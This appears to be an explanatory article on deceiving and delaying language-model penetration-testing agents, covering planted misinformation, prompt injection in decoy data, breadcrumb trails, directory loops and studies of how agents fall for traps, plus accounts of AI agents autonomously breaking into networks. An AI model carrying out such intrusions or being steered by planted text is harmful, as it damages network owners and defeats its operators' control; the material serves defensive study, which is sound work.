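# Deceiving and delaying autonomous attack agents built on language models

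## How a language-model attack agent works and where a defender can reach it

Penetration testing means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find the weak points before a criminal does. The tester scans the network for machines and services, looks for a flaw in one of them, uses it to get in, and then tries to gain further access, such as an administrator's account. Many flaws are publicly known. Each catalogued flaw has a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, and ready-made exploits for the famous ones can be downloaded. People learn penetration testing on capture-the-flag machines, which are deliberately vulnerable computers on which an organiser has hidden a short secret string, the flag. Reading out the flag proves the break-in, so researchers who build attack software can easily use these machines to measure how well it works.

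In an attack agent, a large language model plans and carries out a multi-step intrusion by calling tools and reading their output. The program is the same whether a hired tester or a thief runs it. Earlier programs have automated parts of intrusions for decades, mostly by following fixed rules. Since about 2023, researchers have been using language models to direct the intrusion instead.

Defenders have long used decoys to deceive intruders. A honeypot is a decoy system with no ordinary users, so any contact with it is suspicious. A honeytoken is a fake credential, link or record whose use reveals an intruder. Both ideas date from when intruders were people or simple scanners. Defenders can use them in new ways against a language-model agent, because the agent chooses its next step based on text, and much of that text comes from machines the defender controls.

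### From one command to the next

A language model cannot act on a network by itself. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes how probable each possible next token is, produces one, and repeats. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, sends it a goal and a description of the available tools. The model responds with a command, and the harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. The agent repeats this cycle of observing, planning and acting until it reaches its goal or runs out of budget.

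Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, write the conversation after *i* rounds as

W<sub>i</sub> = S, P<sub>1</sub>, R<sub>1</sub>, …, P<sub>i</sub>, R<sub>i</sub>

where S is the standing instruction that defines the model's role, each P is an input and each R is the model's reply. In the next round the model receives W<sub>i</sub> with P<sub>i+1</sub> added at the end. For an attack agent, the result of a scan or the contents of a file arrive inside that new P. Words from the target therefore sit in the same sequence as the operator's orders, and any of them can shift the next reply. The whole sequence also has to fit into the context window, which held 128,000 tokens in Llama 3 and two million in Gemini 1.5 Pro, both models of 2024. Once the window is full, the oldest material drops out or shrinks to a digest.

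The simplest agents run one model in one conversation. HackingBuddyGPT, an early example, starts with a working command line on a Linux machine and tries only to gain administrator rights there. Attacking a whole network produces too much text for one conversation, so tools such as PentestGPT, PenHeal and AutoAttacker divide the work. A summariser condenses the raw output of each tool. A planner, which Ayzenshteyn and colleagues call the reasoner, adds the summary to a written record of open ports, passwords, hosts and untested ideas, then uses that record to choose the next step. An executor turns that step into an exact command. The same model usually fills all three roles, with a different prompt and a separate context window for each. Early versions needed a person to run the commands and paste the results back, but later ones did both automatically.

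Suppose an agent has gained access to an ordinary user's account on a company's web server. Its store holds the server's address, an old version number for the web software, and a few ranked ideas for attacks, with two CVEs that affect that version at the top. The planner chooses to look through the logs first, and the executor writes a command that prints one. Among the log's four hundred lines is a payload, a note the defender planted earlier, which falsely states that the machine is up to date and no known CVE affects it. The summariser reduces the log to three sentences but keeps the note, because the state of the updates matters to an intruder. The planner records the note in the store as a finding. When it next ranks its ideas, it no longer rates the two CVEs as worth trying, and the executor writes a command unrelated to the real vulnerability.

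The defender never touches the model in this example. The summary also omits where the line appeared and any hint of who wrote it, so little remains that could lead the planner to reject it. The example is simplified, but Ayzenshteyn and colleagues produced the effect by adding a single line, which made the model drop the CVEs it had been considering.

The defender cannot reach most of the agent. The model's weights, the operator's instructions and the harness code are all on the attacker's side, and the defender usually cannot tell which model the agent uses. The defender can influence the agent only through the return path, which carries text from the target systems back to the agent. Any piece of text that the agent may read there counts as a data point. Examples include file names, host names, web addresses, configuration lines, comments in a web page's source, and service banners, the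 greetings that servers send to anything that connects to them. The defender can choose what the data points contain, how many there are and, to some extent, how long they take to read.

### A game in which the defender moves first

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues model this situation as a two-player game. The attacker, A, is a single autonomous agent of the divided kind, with a Linux terminal and the usual penetration-testing tools. It wins by gaining root access (complete administrative control) on any one host. The defender, D, is a person who manages a network of hosts H<sub>1</sub> to H<sub>n</sub>. Each host H<sub>i</sub> holds a set of data points X<sub>i</sub>, and X is the union of these sets.

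D moves first and turns X into an altered collection X′ by adding text to existing data points or creating new ones. A then takes any number of steps. In an exploring step, A runs a tool *t*, which returns part of the altered collection, Collect(*t*) ⊆ X′. A summarizes and stores this part and uses it in planning, as before. In an exploiting step, A uses what it has gathered to take over another account or machine. A does not know which members of X′ are payloads. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds.

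D's changes must not break anything or confuse legitimate users. D may use comments in web pages, unused configuration fields, banners and invented log entries, but may not rename the staff's files. This constraint is harder to satisfy than the examples suggest, because administrators read logs too, and a false note about updates could mislead a colleague on the next shift as easily as an agent.

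A payload can be misinformation or a prompt injection. Misinformation is a false statement that works because the agent treats it as true, while a prompt injection is planted text that acts as an instruction and competes with the operator's instructions. Of the 15 techniques Ayzenshteyn and colleagues describe, 11 use misinformation and only one requires prompt injection.

D has three aims, which are to stop the agent, delay it and detect it. D stops the agent if it abandons or fails every attempt to compromise a host. D delays it if, for example, useless leads slow it down enough for people to respond. D detects it by obtaining definitive evidence of its presence, ideally with proof that the intruder is a language model and not a person. These aims depend on the rest of the organisation to very different degrees. A trap that stops the agent works even when no staff are present, but delay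 helps only if someone is going to respond, and the value of detection depends on how well people respond to the alarm.

One important assumption of the game is that no human steps in during the run if A fails or gets stuck in a loop. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues argue that an attacker who has to supervise each run loses the speed and scale that made the agent attractive, and is back to testing by hand. This seems right for an attacker who sweeps through thousands of networks looking for an easy one, but it is less convincing for a patient group that wants one particular company and can have an operator check the screen now and then. For persistent attackers, they make the weaker claim that the friction forces a human to intervene and so takes up the attacker's time. That is still useful, but only as a way to delay the attack.

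In the textbook game, the leader works out the follower's best reply before committing to a move. The second difficulty is that a black-box defender cannot do this, because they know nothing about the attacker's model, harness or instructions. They have to rely instead on the general claim that the same weaknesses recur across language models because they arise from the way all such models learn and generate text. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues argue for this claim and expect it to hold for future models, but they developed their payloads on GPT-4o and tested them on other models of the same generation. If a newer model no longer has a weakness, moving first becomes a handicap, because a fixed trap stays the same while the attacker improves. As future work, they suggest that the defender could watch the agent's progress and introduce new traps or targeted misinformation during the attack.

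### The first papers, October 2024

The idea of using a model's weaknesses against an attacker appeared in several papers within a few weeks. In *The Best Defense is a Good Offense*, a preprint of 20 October, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2024) named four weaknesses: bias from training data, trust in input, limited memory, and "tunneled search", which means following one lead to its end before looking at another. They sorted the possible defences into 11 strategies and 28 techniques, and later reworked this catalogue for the 2025 paper. In the same month, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese presented Mantis, a system that hides instructions to the attacking model in the replies of decoy services. Reworr and Volkov described a honeypot built to catch AI agents on the open internet. Heckel and Weller let models attack machines on an isolated network and tested whether prompt injection could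 disrupt the models.

### Attack agents in real networks, 2026

In October 2024 this was largely preparation for an attacker few defenders had met. Two years later such attacks were under way, and the best-known tool for them was ARTEX, an open-source framework for AI-driven penetration testing. Google's *ARTEX and Friends*, published on 30 October 2026, gave organisations guidance on defending against intruders who were using ARTEX and similar frameworks at machine speed. On 13 November the FBI issued an alert that, according to Todd's *FBI ARTEX Alert*, traced ARTEX campaigns back to at least August. The targets included banks, government bodies, hospitals, and energy and semiconductor companies. Some of the intruders went from picking a target to holding privileged access in less than three hours.

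Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have abused the framework, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet, which Microsoft's naming scheme ties to China and North Korea respectively. The groups were already mapping networks, attacking credentials and exploiting web applications, and they used ARTEX to speed up that work. Because these were established operations that had added an agent, defenders can't safely assume that it ran unsupervised. Less established attackers have a different reason to use such frameworks. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) points out that frameworks that chain the steps of an intrusion together also lower the skill an intruder needs.

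Withdrawing ARTEX's code did not stop the tool from spreading. The developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub in October, but copies and a commercial version stayed in circulation. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports 8,427 ARTEX control consoles visible on the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. This is not a count of intrusions, and some of the consoles may well belong to honest testers.

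The best-documented example of this loop involves a similar framework, CyberStrikeAI. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) relates Microsoft's reconstruction of a break-in at an internet provider. Within seven minutes of the first recovered command, the intruder was querying subscriber records. By the thirteenth minute, it had placed web shells, small scripts that give remote control of a server, on three neighbouring machines. When direct connections to the outside failed, the intruder set up one of the servers as an internal relay. When a probe of an Oracle database service failed, the agent changed a packet offset from 26 to 28 bytes, raised the timeout from six seconds to eight, and tried again.

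The agent received a failed response from the target and issued a different command, apparently with no operator in between. Agents correct their mistakes by reading the target's responses, so a defender can deceive them by sending false ones. Because an agent can correct itself, a crude obstacle may only prompt another attempt. Decipher leaves open whether a human was guiding the operation as a whole, so it is unclear from this case whether anyone would have helped the agent if it had got stuck.

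Other cases come closer to the game's no-rescue assumption. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a campaign that took thousands of credentials in under six hours. A person seems to have made the initial break-in and assembled the framework, but troubleshooting then ran without an operator. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) covers a more autonomous system, which Google described in November and its analysts call exploit_agent. It compares widely used software before and after each security update, infers which flaw the update repaired, drafts an exploit and launches it, with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion. The no-rescue assumption looks reasonable for an attacker like that, at least until its owner reads the results.

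The FBI's analysis of ARTEX installations under attackers' control, quoted by Decipher, found that they used mostly Chinese models, with the DeepSeek Flash family by far the most common. The reasons were capability, low cost and a lack of observable safeguards once the attacker had presented the job as penetration testing. A defender can use these findings to judge what to expect on average, but not to identify the model behind a particular intrusion, and so remains a black-box defender. A trap that relies on the model's safeguards may fail because the model may have none.

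The best evidence on how far the strongest agents can get comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for attack exercises. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network that takes 32 steps to take over. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI reported that it completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, covers a much harder range. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that its design also went through threat modelling and a security review. Both Astra models compromised Zero Energy in every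 completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Neither point much weakens the result as a measure of skill. It matters more for deception that no security team was watching. AISI had acknowledged in an earlier report on trends in frontier AI that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. An agent in such a test loses nothing by being noisy, and no defender can use the time it takes. The range therefore tested only whether good conventional security would stop the agent, without any benefit from delay or detection, and it did not stop these two models. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Thesis9, which would be ample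 time for a security team that knew the agent was there.

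## Trust in input and the use of false evidence

Fourteen of the 15 techniques that Ayzenshteyn and colleagues describe depend at least partly on a weakness they call reliance on untrusted input. An agent trusts its input when it treats text returned by the target as evidence about the target. If a banner gives a version number, the agent becomes more confident that the server runs that version, and it plans accordingly. This is sensible on most networks, because administrators rarely have a reason to lie in a configuration file, but it becomes a weakness when whoever writes the text wants the attack to fail.

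An agent's trust in what it collects is best understood as a default that contrary evidence can overturn. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues make the stronger claim that an agent accepts everything it collects as valid, where a human tester might question an inconsistency. That is too strong for the agents of 2026. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, planted fake secrets for the ARTEX framework to find. ARTEX reported a fake secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs, but in 7 others it recorded the value and questioned it, usually after noticing an inconsistency.

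### False statements, orders and hallucinations

Misinformation is a false statement that the agent treats as true, while a prompt injection is an instruction that it follows. Prompt injection would have no effect on a model that never followed instructions found in files or web pages. A forged log entry saying that a flaw had been fixed could still mislead that model, because the entry contains no instructions.

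Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *AgentLSD*. They use "adversarial task contamination" for any misleading material that someone adds to a task while leaving the real solution intact, whether or not it contains an instruction. The categories overlap in practice. One of their traps is a visible note that gives a false location for the administrators' area and suggests looking there, so it is both a false statement and a mild instruction. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues planted similar notes from an invented IT colleague. They count such a note as misinformation if the agent complies because the suggestion seems to serve its own goal.

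A defender who uses misinformation chooses the false statement, whereas a hallucination is a false statement that the model produces without any source on the target. The defender can provoke a hallucination, for example by promising a password that does not exist, but cannot choose what the model will invent.

The distinction affects how long a defence will work. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist prompt injection. Teaching a model to ignore orders in its data does not teach it which data are true. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues saw an early sign of this when they added prompt-injection wording to their payloads. Most techniques became less successful, often because the model recognised an attempt to manipulate it, but false claims about the state of the host became more successful, at least on the models of 2024.

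### The argument from trust

The case for planting false evidence rests on the premises that an attack agent must act on what the target returns and that it often cannot easily check whether a statement is true. If both hold, a false statement should change the agent's plan.

An agent outside an unfamiliar network knows little about it beyond what the network returns, so it generally has to act on the target's text. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues told GPT-4o about their defences and instructed it to avoid them. The payloads then almost never worked, but the agent also rejected 94% of the harmless data points, which would leave it with very little to attack.

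An agent may still not need the text that contains false evidence. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, gave a model of 9.7 billion parameters a web service that leaked a genuine key and also contained decoys, including a backup file with a fake key. The agent read the genuine key, exported the protected records within six requests and never opened a decoy. When Ghifiardi replaced the leaked key with a fake, a smaller model used the fake in 19 of 20 sessions, but removing the leak alone protected the records just as well. In a further trial, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but fetched the fake one, used it instead and lost its access. These trials used small models and were mostly single runs, but they suggest that false evidence must be something the agent needs, or at least encounters on the way to something it needs.

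There are better measurements of the resources that checking uses, but they come from a related task. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that search source code for undiscovered flaws. Over 300 runs with the model Qwen3.8-Flash, checking a suspected flaw used 11.1 times as much of the budget as suspecting it, and checks used 73.8% of the budget overall. On average, the agents suspected 32 flaws per run and began checking 24 of them. They abandoned 63% of the checks they started.

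Zhang and colleagues turned this into a defence called RedHerring, which adds safe code that looks like a known kind of flaw. The dangerous-looking part sits behind a condition that no input can satisfy. In one version the defender picks two large primes, *p* and *q*, publishes only their product N = *pq*, and chooses a number A that is not a square modulo either prime. The code behind the condition runs only if an input *x* satisfies

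*x*² ≡ A (mod N)

No such *x* exists, because a solution would make A a square modulo both primes, which it is not. The defender knows *p* and *q* and can confirm this quickly. The attacker sees only N and A, and deciding from them whether a solution exists is the quadratic residuosity problem, which cryptographers believe to be hard. The defender also chooses A so that a standard quick test, the Jacobi symbol, gives the same result as for a real square.

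Across 33 open-source projects and five models, RedHerring reduced the number of real flaws the agents found by 38.7% to 60.4%. An agent warned that decoys might be present still found 37.2% fewer flaws than an agent given the same warning and code without decoys. However, an intruder on a live network often has easier checks available, such as trying to log in to find out whether a password works.

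Even if both premises hold, an agent that cannot check a statement might ignore it, so experiments are needed to show whether false statements change what agents do. Roh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang, Yu and Yang, which found that agents that operate a computer by sight click on adversarial pop-ups. Golinelli and colleagues ran an experiment closer to an intrusion. They wrote 11 small web applications, each with a real vulnerability and a hidden flag, and ran the same agents with and without a single planted trap, leaving the vulnerability and the way to exploit it unchanged. They report the trap results for five applications that the models could often solve without the trap, so a drop in success probably reflects the trap rather than the difficulty of the task.

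The traps' effect on success varied widely between models. The most damaging traps pointed the agent towards a decoy goal or a tempting place to explore, and they reduced GPT-OSS 120B's successes by roughly half to two-thirds. DeepSeek-V4 Flash lost fewer successes, and Gemma-4 31B lost almost none. GPT-5 also lost some, but Golinelli and colleagues tested it only against the five traps that had hurt the other models most. The effect on effort was much more consistent. Agents that still found the flag typically needed about 20 turns more than the 10 to 30 that a success usually took without a trap.

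Fake flags and false signs of success changed the outcome less often. One likely reason is that the agents could submit any candidate flag to a checking service and immediately find out whether it was right. Nobody had told the agents to expect deception, so the results describe unsuspecting agents. A false statement usually delays such agents and sometimes makes the attack fail.

### Two claims that there is nothing to attack

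Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested two claims meant to make an agent stop attacking a host. The first, used in the log entry from the web-server example, was that an update had fixed all known CVEs. The second was just that the host had no vulnerabilities, and in some cases the model repeated this as its own finding.

The narrower claim about updates is only that the host is not vulnerable to any catalogued flaw. An agent could believe it and still look for weak passwords or careless configuration, which have no CVE. The claim is plausible, though, because update logs do contain such entries. The claim that a host has no vulnerabilities at all would rule out those routes too, but no administrator could know it to be true, and a more careful model seems more likely to discount it.

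Both claims are hard to test because no number of failed exploits can prove them, although one working exploit would refute either. A failed exploit is also weak evidence. When PentestGPT attacked the undefended machines in the same study, its exploits failed mainly because of its own syntax errors. An agent that has read the false claim may treat such a failure as confirmation. If it accepts the claim from the start, it does not make the attempts that could refute it.

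Planted claims also persist. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found that a model retained a planted statement and factored it into all later steps, even when the statement was out of place, such as a note about CVEs inside a web page's code. PentestGPT keeps every possible lead in its written record without checking whether it is legitimate, so a false lead stays there unless something identifies it as malicious. Summaries that omit the source of a statement probably also help false claims persist.

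Their larger test supports the claim about odd places. They put 249 payloads into each of 17 kinds of data point, and the success rate varied little between kinds. The evidence that false claims ruin an attack is less direct, because they generally counted misinformation as successful once it had entered the agent's notes.

In newer frameworks, the agent's notes can outlast a single attack. Roh and colleagues used one copy of ARTEX for all the runs in which it was the attacker, and its database of findings persisted between tasks. In 147 of 176 recorded runs, its tools returned records from other tasks. The researchers did not want this carryover, and they could not establish whether it helped or misled the agent. A false finding from one network might therefore affect the same attacker's work on another.

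### Which false claims should last

Some false claims take more work to check than others. An agent can test a fake password with one login attempt and a fake link with one request. A false version number takes longer, because the agent may have to find and run an exploit for that version and then work out why it failed. No test can confirm a claim that a system has no flaws. The difference can appear within a single file. ARTEX dismissed a planted administrator password once the login failed, but reported the planted key beside it as genuine.

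False claims that an agent can easily check should become less effective as agents become more thorough. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that fixed traps of several kinds affected, on average, fewer than a fifth of the steps taken by six recent models. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues expect misinformation to remain effective whatever the size of the model. This is plausible for claims that are hard to check, because an agent that reasons better can spot contradictions but still can't learn facts that the target never reveals.

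An attack agent may lose little by ignoring a claim, even one that is hard to check. For example, an agent that can launch dozens of exploits in a few minutes can try them on a host that is supposedly up to date and waste little time. A false claim is therefore most likely to keep working if it is hard to check and the agent would lose a lot by ignoring it.

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) describes a test of a claim of this kind. Tracebit, which sells decoys, ran agents in a test environment on Amazon's cloud and planted a fake security report that labelled the real targets as decoys. An agent can check the report only by touching a target, which sets off an alarm if the report is true. Ignoring the report carries the same risk. Across GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek, the number of runs that reached at least one objective fell from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Some agents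 stopped early and left exploitable targets alone.

That is a very large effect, but it may not carry over to the strongest agents. When Tracebit combined the report with its eight other techniques, OpenAI's Astra still reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs, and Claude Opus did so in 3 of 10. The trick also works only if the attacker wants to avoid detection. Someone attacking thousands of networks may accept setting off an alarm and move on.

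### Agents that name a trap and still act on it

*Honeyquest for LLMs*, a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton, challenges the assumption made so far that a false item works only if the agent believes it is real. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from their company, Horizon3.ai, gives the main results. The researchers adapted *Honeyquest* (2024), a questionnaire that Kahlhofer and colleagues had used to measure how tempting different decoys are to people. Each of its 174 queries shows material that an intruder might collect, such as a list of files or web requests. Some lines are harmless, some reveal a real weakness and some are bait. The respondent marks the lines worth attacking and the lines to avoid.

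Prinos and colleagues put the queries to 21 models from 10 providers and collected 10,962 decisions, an average of three for each model and query. The models chose the traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for the 47 human security testers in the earlier study. Even when a model had mentioned a trap in its reasoning, it chose the trap 73.4% of the time and avoided it only 20% of the time. Models that noticed traps more often were no better at avoiding them (rank correlation 0.08, *p* = 0.73). Claude Opus 4.8 recognised traps in 98% of its reasoning and chose 73% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick recognised traps in 10% and chose 68%.

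The gap between recognising a trap and avoiding it may be smaller than these figures suggest. *Hacking the Hackers* quotes three models that attacked traps, and only Claude Opus 4.7 clearly suspects the item it then attacks. Kimi K2.5 correctly names two lines as bait and then attacks a third, which is also bait. Claude Opus 4.8 attacks a trap after saying that nothing looks like one. If many of the other cases resemble Kimi's, the models noticed some deception without knowing which line to avoid.

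The models were also readier than people to mark anything. They correctly identified 77.6% of the real weaknesses, against 44% for the human testers, so they attacked real and false items at almost the same rate. Under the conditions of a questionnaire that is a reasonable policy. Let *p* be the chance that an item is genuine, V the value of a genuine item and C the cost of touching a trap. An attacker does best to act whenever

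*p*V > (1 − *p*)C

Marking a line on a questionnaire triggers no alarm, so C is close to zero and even a suspicious item is worth marking. In a real intrusion, C could be the loss of the whole operation, and an agent that understood this might behave quite differently than it does on the questionnaire.

In the one comparison with live attacks, Roh and colleagues set Claude Opus 4.8 against real web applications with planted secrets, and it never submitted a fake one in 80 runs. Its brief included a list of typical kinds of bait and an instruction to verify them, which the questionnaire may not have included. Submitting a secret also comes later than touching a trap, so an agent can set off the alarm by opening a decoy, then decide that the contents are false and carry on without submitting them.

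The questionnaire results are another reason to value bait more as an alarm than as a distraction. The presence of bait reduced human testers' attacks on real weaknesses by 22%, but it made no statistically detectable difference for the models, which marked both the bait and the real weakness.

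## Training bias, tunnel vision and the use of lures and loops

Trust in input explains why an agent accepts a false statement. But a network contains far more than an intruder has time to read or attack, so a defender also needs to know which leads the agent will pick and how long it will stay with each. Training bias is the tendency to favour vulnerabilities, names and attack patterns that were common in the model's training text. Tunnel vision is the tendency to exhaust one lead before trying another.

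An agent can have either weakness without the other. If it had only training bias, it would try a famous exploit first but move on a few minutes after that failed. An agent with only tunnel vision would get stuck on whatever lead it found first, which the defender could not predict. An agent with both is much easier to trap, because the defender can lure it with something familiar and then prolong the attack. Familiar attacks also tend to have many variants, so the agent can keep trying for a long time without repeating itself.

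*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent PentestGPT got stuck on one approach with no deception involved. The target was Falafel, a hard practice machine from the training site Hack The Box. PentestGPT extracted some hashed (scrambled) passwords and took the obvious next step of trying to recover the originals with a cracking tool. It made 47 failed attempts with various word lists and rules. It never considered the real way in, which used a quirk in how the target site's code compared hashes and did not require the original password.

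### The pull of the familiar

A language model learns by predicting the next token, so common wording in its training text influences it more than rare wording. Developers remove duplicate documents, but many different tutorials about the same well-known flaws remain. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues infer that models will favour those flaws. In their 2024 preprint, they had already attributed PentestGPT's needless brute-force guessing to training bias.

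Newer agents show the same preference for well-known attacks. In *MazeRunner*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built an attack agent with a separate component that reviews failures and can recommend a different approach. On a practice machine called Garfield, the solution depended on an unusual weakness in account permissions. The agent tried Zerologon, PetitPotam, Kerberoasting and password guessing, all standard attacks on Windows networks, and never reached the right one. It kept switching between standard attacks instead of getting stuck on one. A harness can therefore reduce tunnel vision without removing training bias.

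*Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of human testers, found something similar when people worked with a model. Two testers without a model broke into the internal networks through a gateway running the router software VyOS. None of the 20 testers with a model got in that way, and the model attempted it for only one of them, who had told it to. Attack paths tended to repeat when the model and settings were the same.

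Lim, Ju and colleagues (2026) found in *CyBiasBench* that models only partly share these preferences. Since the models are trained on much the same public material, this suggests that frequency in training text does not fully explain the preferences. The researchers ran five agents against three vulnerable web applications, using four versions of the instructions and three repetitions, and sorted the agents' requests into ten families of attack. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex most often probed for exposed information. Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred SQL injection, which means slipping database commands into a website's input, and GLM 5.1 preferred to bypass the login. On average, the mix of attacks varied less between versions of the instructions than between agents.

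Lim and colleagues measured how widely each agent spread its attempts by their entropy,

H = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log₂ *p*<sub>i</sub>

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of attempts that went to family *i*. Even use of all ten families would give about 3.32 bits. Claude averaged 2.61, roughly equivalent to even use of six families, and Gemini averaged 1.12, equivalent to just over two. Gemini's results also help to separate the two weaknesses. In an average session, two-thirds of its attempts went to a single family, but SQL injection, its overall favourite, had a selection rate of only 22.7%. Gemini usually concentrated on one family without always choosing the same one, which looks more like tunnel vision than a fixed preference. The three targets may also have invited different attacks.

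In another 450 sessions, Lim and colleagues told the agents to prioritise a particular family. The agents complied less when the instruction went against their usual preferences. A black-box defender therefore can't count on one lure to attract every agent, and has reason to plant several kinds.

### Lures with a famous name

A defender can exploit training bias directly by putting a false version number, one associated with a famous bug, in a fake log or configuration file. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues used the number of an old version of the encryption library OpenSSL. The agent associates that version with Heartbleed, a bug made public in 2014 that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, so it tries to exploit Heartbleed on a server that does not have the bug.

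Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found that false version numbers worked more often when they pointed to notoriously vulnerable versions, and they suggest this is because those versions appear often in training data. But a famous bug also usually has a ready-made exploit that is quick to try, so a careful human tester might start there too. Comparing a famous bug with an obscure one that has an equally convenient exploit would help separate these explanations.

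*CyBiasBench* gives some indirect support for training bias, because agents spent many attempts on attack families that rarely worked. Of the five agents, GPT-5.2 Codex favoured a single family most strongly overall and had the lowest average success rate. But an attack family is much broader than a single bug, so the results don't test the Heartbleed lure directly.

A false software version can be a useful lure even if the exploit fails quickly. An agent that treats the version as real may send requests specific to it, and a defender who knows the version is false can watch for them.

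### Trails and nested directories

A breadcrumb trail leads an agent away from an important machine one clue at a time. In the version Ayzenshteyn and colleagues describe, a log on one host records an administrator's login from a second host. The agent connects to the second host, where another log points to a third, and so on. The trail works because the agent takes the logs as accurate, associates administrators with valuable access and keeps following the same lead. The trail only delays the attack, since an agent that reaches the end can still go back to the important machine.

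Tunnel vision resembles depth-first search, a standard method for exploring branching options. Suppose an agent has ten leads, and one starts a long chain of further leads. A depth-first searcher that enters the chain follows it to the end before looking at the other nine, whereas a breadth-first searcher looks at all ten before going a level deeper.

The order in which an agent explores its options determines how much delay a defender can cause. If a false chain is *d* steps long and the real attack is *m* steps long, a depth-first agent that starts with the false chain loses *d* steps, and the defender can make *d* as large as they like. An agent that alternates between the two loses only about *m* steps, however long the false chain is.

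Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested this by giving PentestGPT access to a file server with many ordinary directories. One directory, whose name suggested private documents, contained a chain of 250 nested directories with similarly enticing names. In 20 trials, the agent consistently followed the chain to the deepest level.

The experiment does not separate tunnel vision from other explanations for the agent's persistence. The enticing directory names may have renewed its interest at every level, and a test using nested directories with dull names would have shown how much the names mattered. Each step also succeeded, so the agent never encountered a failure that might have made it reconsider. Mantis, one of the other systems from October 2024, goes further by offering the attacker an endless file system. Neither kind of trap delays an agent that never opens it, like the one in Ghifiardi's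 first trial.

### Files that point to each other

A defender can also make a short trail endless by turning it into a loop. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues planted three files, each directing the reader to the next for a secret username or password, with the last pointing back to the first. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo recognised the loop but still returned to the files to "double check" them, on the grounds that they must have missed something.

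The models went back to the three files because they still treated the password as real, even though they had identified the files as already read. The loop therefore results as much from trust in input as from tunnel vision. Depth-first search alone does not explain it, because a standard depth-first program marks the places it has visited and would stop after reading each file once.

The same belief seems to have led to hallucinations. When PentestGPT ran on GPT-4o, it began to invent hidden files after 3 cycles and hidden credentials after 8. It imagined evidence that would make the files it had read true instead of concluding that they were false. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues report these counts as an example and left loops out of their larger test of 249 payloads, so the counts are not a reliable guide to when other agents will start to hallucinate.

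Ayzenshteyn and colleagues listed loops as a way to delay an attack in their 2024 preprint, and as a way to stop one in 2025. A loop can stop an attack only if the agent has no limit on repetition and no operator to step in. Even without those conditions, a loop helps a defender who monitors the files, because repeated visits to the same worthless files are good evidence of an intruder.

### Why agents search this way

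Ayzenshteyn and colleagues attribute tunnel vision to the way language models generate text. They argue that a model commits to a single path without reassessing it because it does not reason along several paths in parallel. They expect the problem to persist in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, because those steps are still generated one token at a time. They also suggest that the cause may be the context window, which contains a single line of past actions for the model to continue.

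The difference between these explanations matters to defenders because it affects how attackers could remove the weakness. If the cause is the content of the context window, attackers can change the harness, but if it is generation itself, they need a different kind of model.

An agent that generates text in sequence need not search depth-first. A computer program can execute one instruction at a time and still search breadth-first if it keeps a list of unexplored options. A model can likewise write down its leads, note that one has failed and return to another. Li and colleagues observed that Kimi K3, a recent model running in a general-purpose coding harness, could sometimes use feedback to revise its actions without an elaborate external planner. The model also found routes that were not in the official solutions, but it often needed a large and unpredictable budget to succeed.

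The context explanation has better evidence. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) describes an early study of three models, in which researchers manually classified the causes of failure in 195 penetration-testing trials. The models had a strong tendency to work on the most recent task. This tendency is enough to produce depth-first search, because an agent that always follows its newest lead goes one level deeper each time.

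Li and colleagues describe a similar effect, in which failed attempts at a task accumulate in the context and draw the model's attention back to that task. When they removed the component that reviews failures, their agent completed 51.5% of the subtasks, down from 73.5%, and used over 80% more tokens. Both versions used GPT-5.2, so the difference came from the harness alone. The test used five machines that the full system had already broken into, which may exaggerate the component's benefit.

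Deng and colleagues propose another cause, which is that agents do not estimate how difficult a path is while they are on it. Their agent, PentestGPT v2, calculates a difficulty index for each branch of the attack:

TDI = 0.3*Ĥ* + 0.3(1 − *E*) + 0.2*C* + 0.2(1 − *S*)

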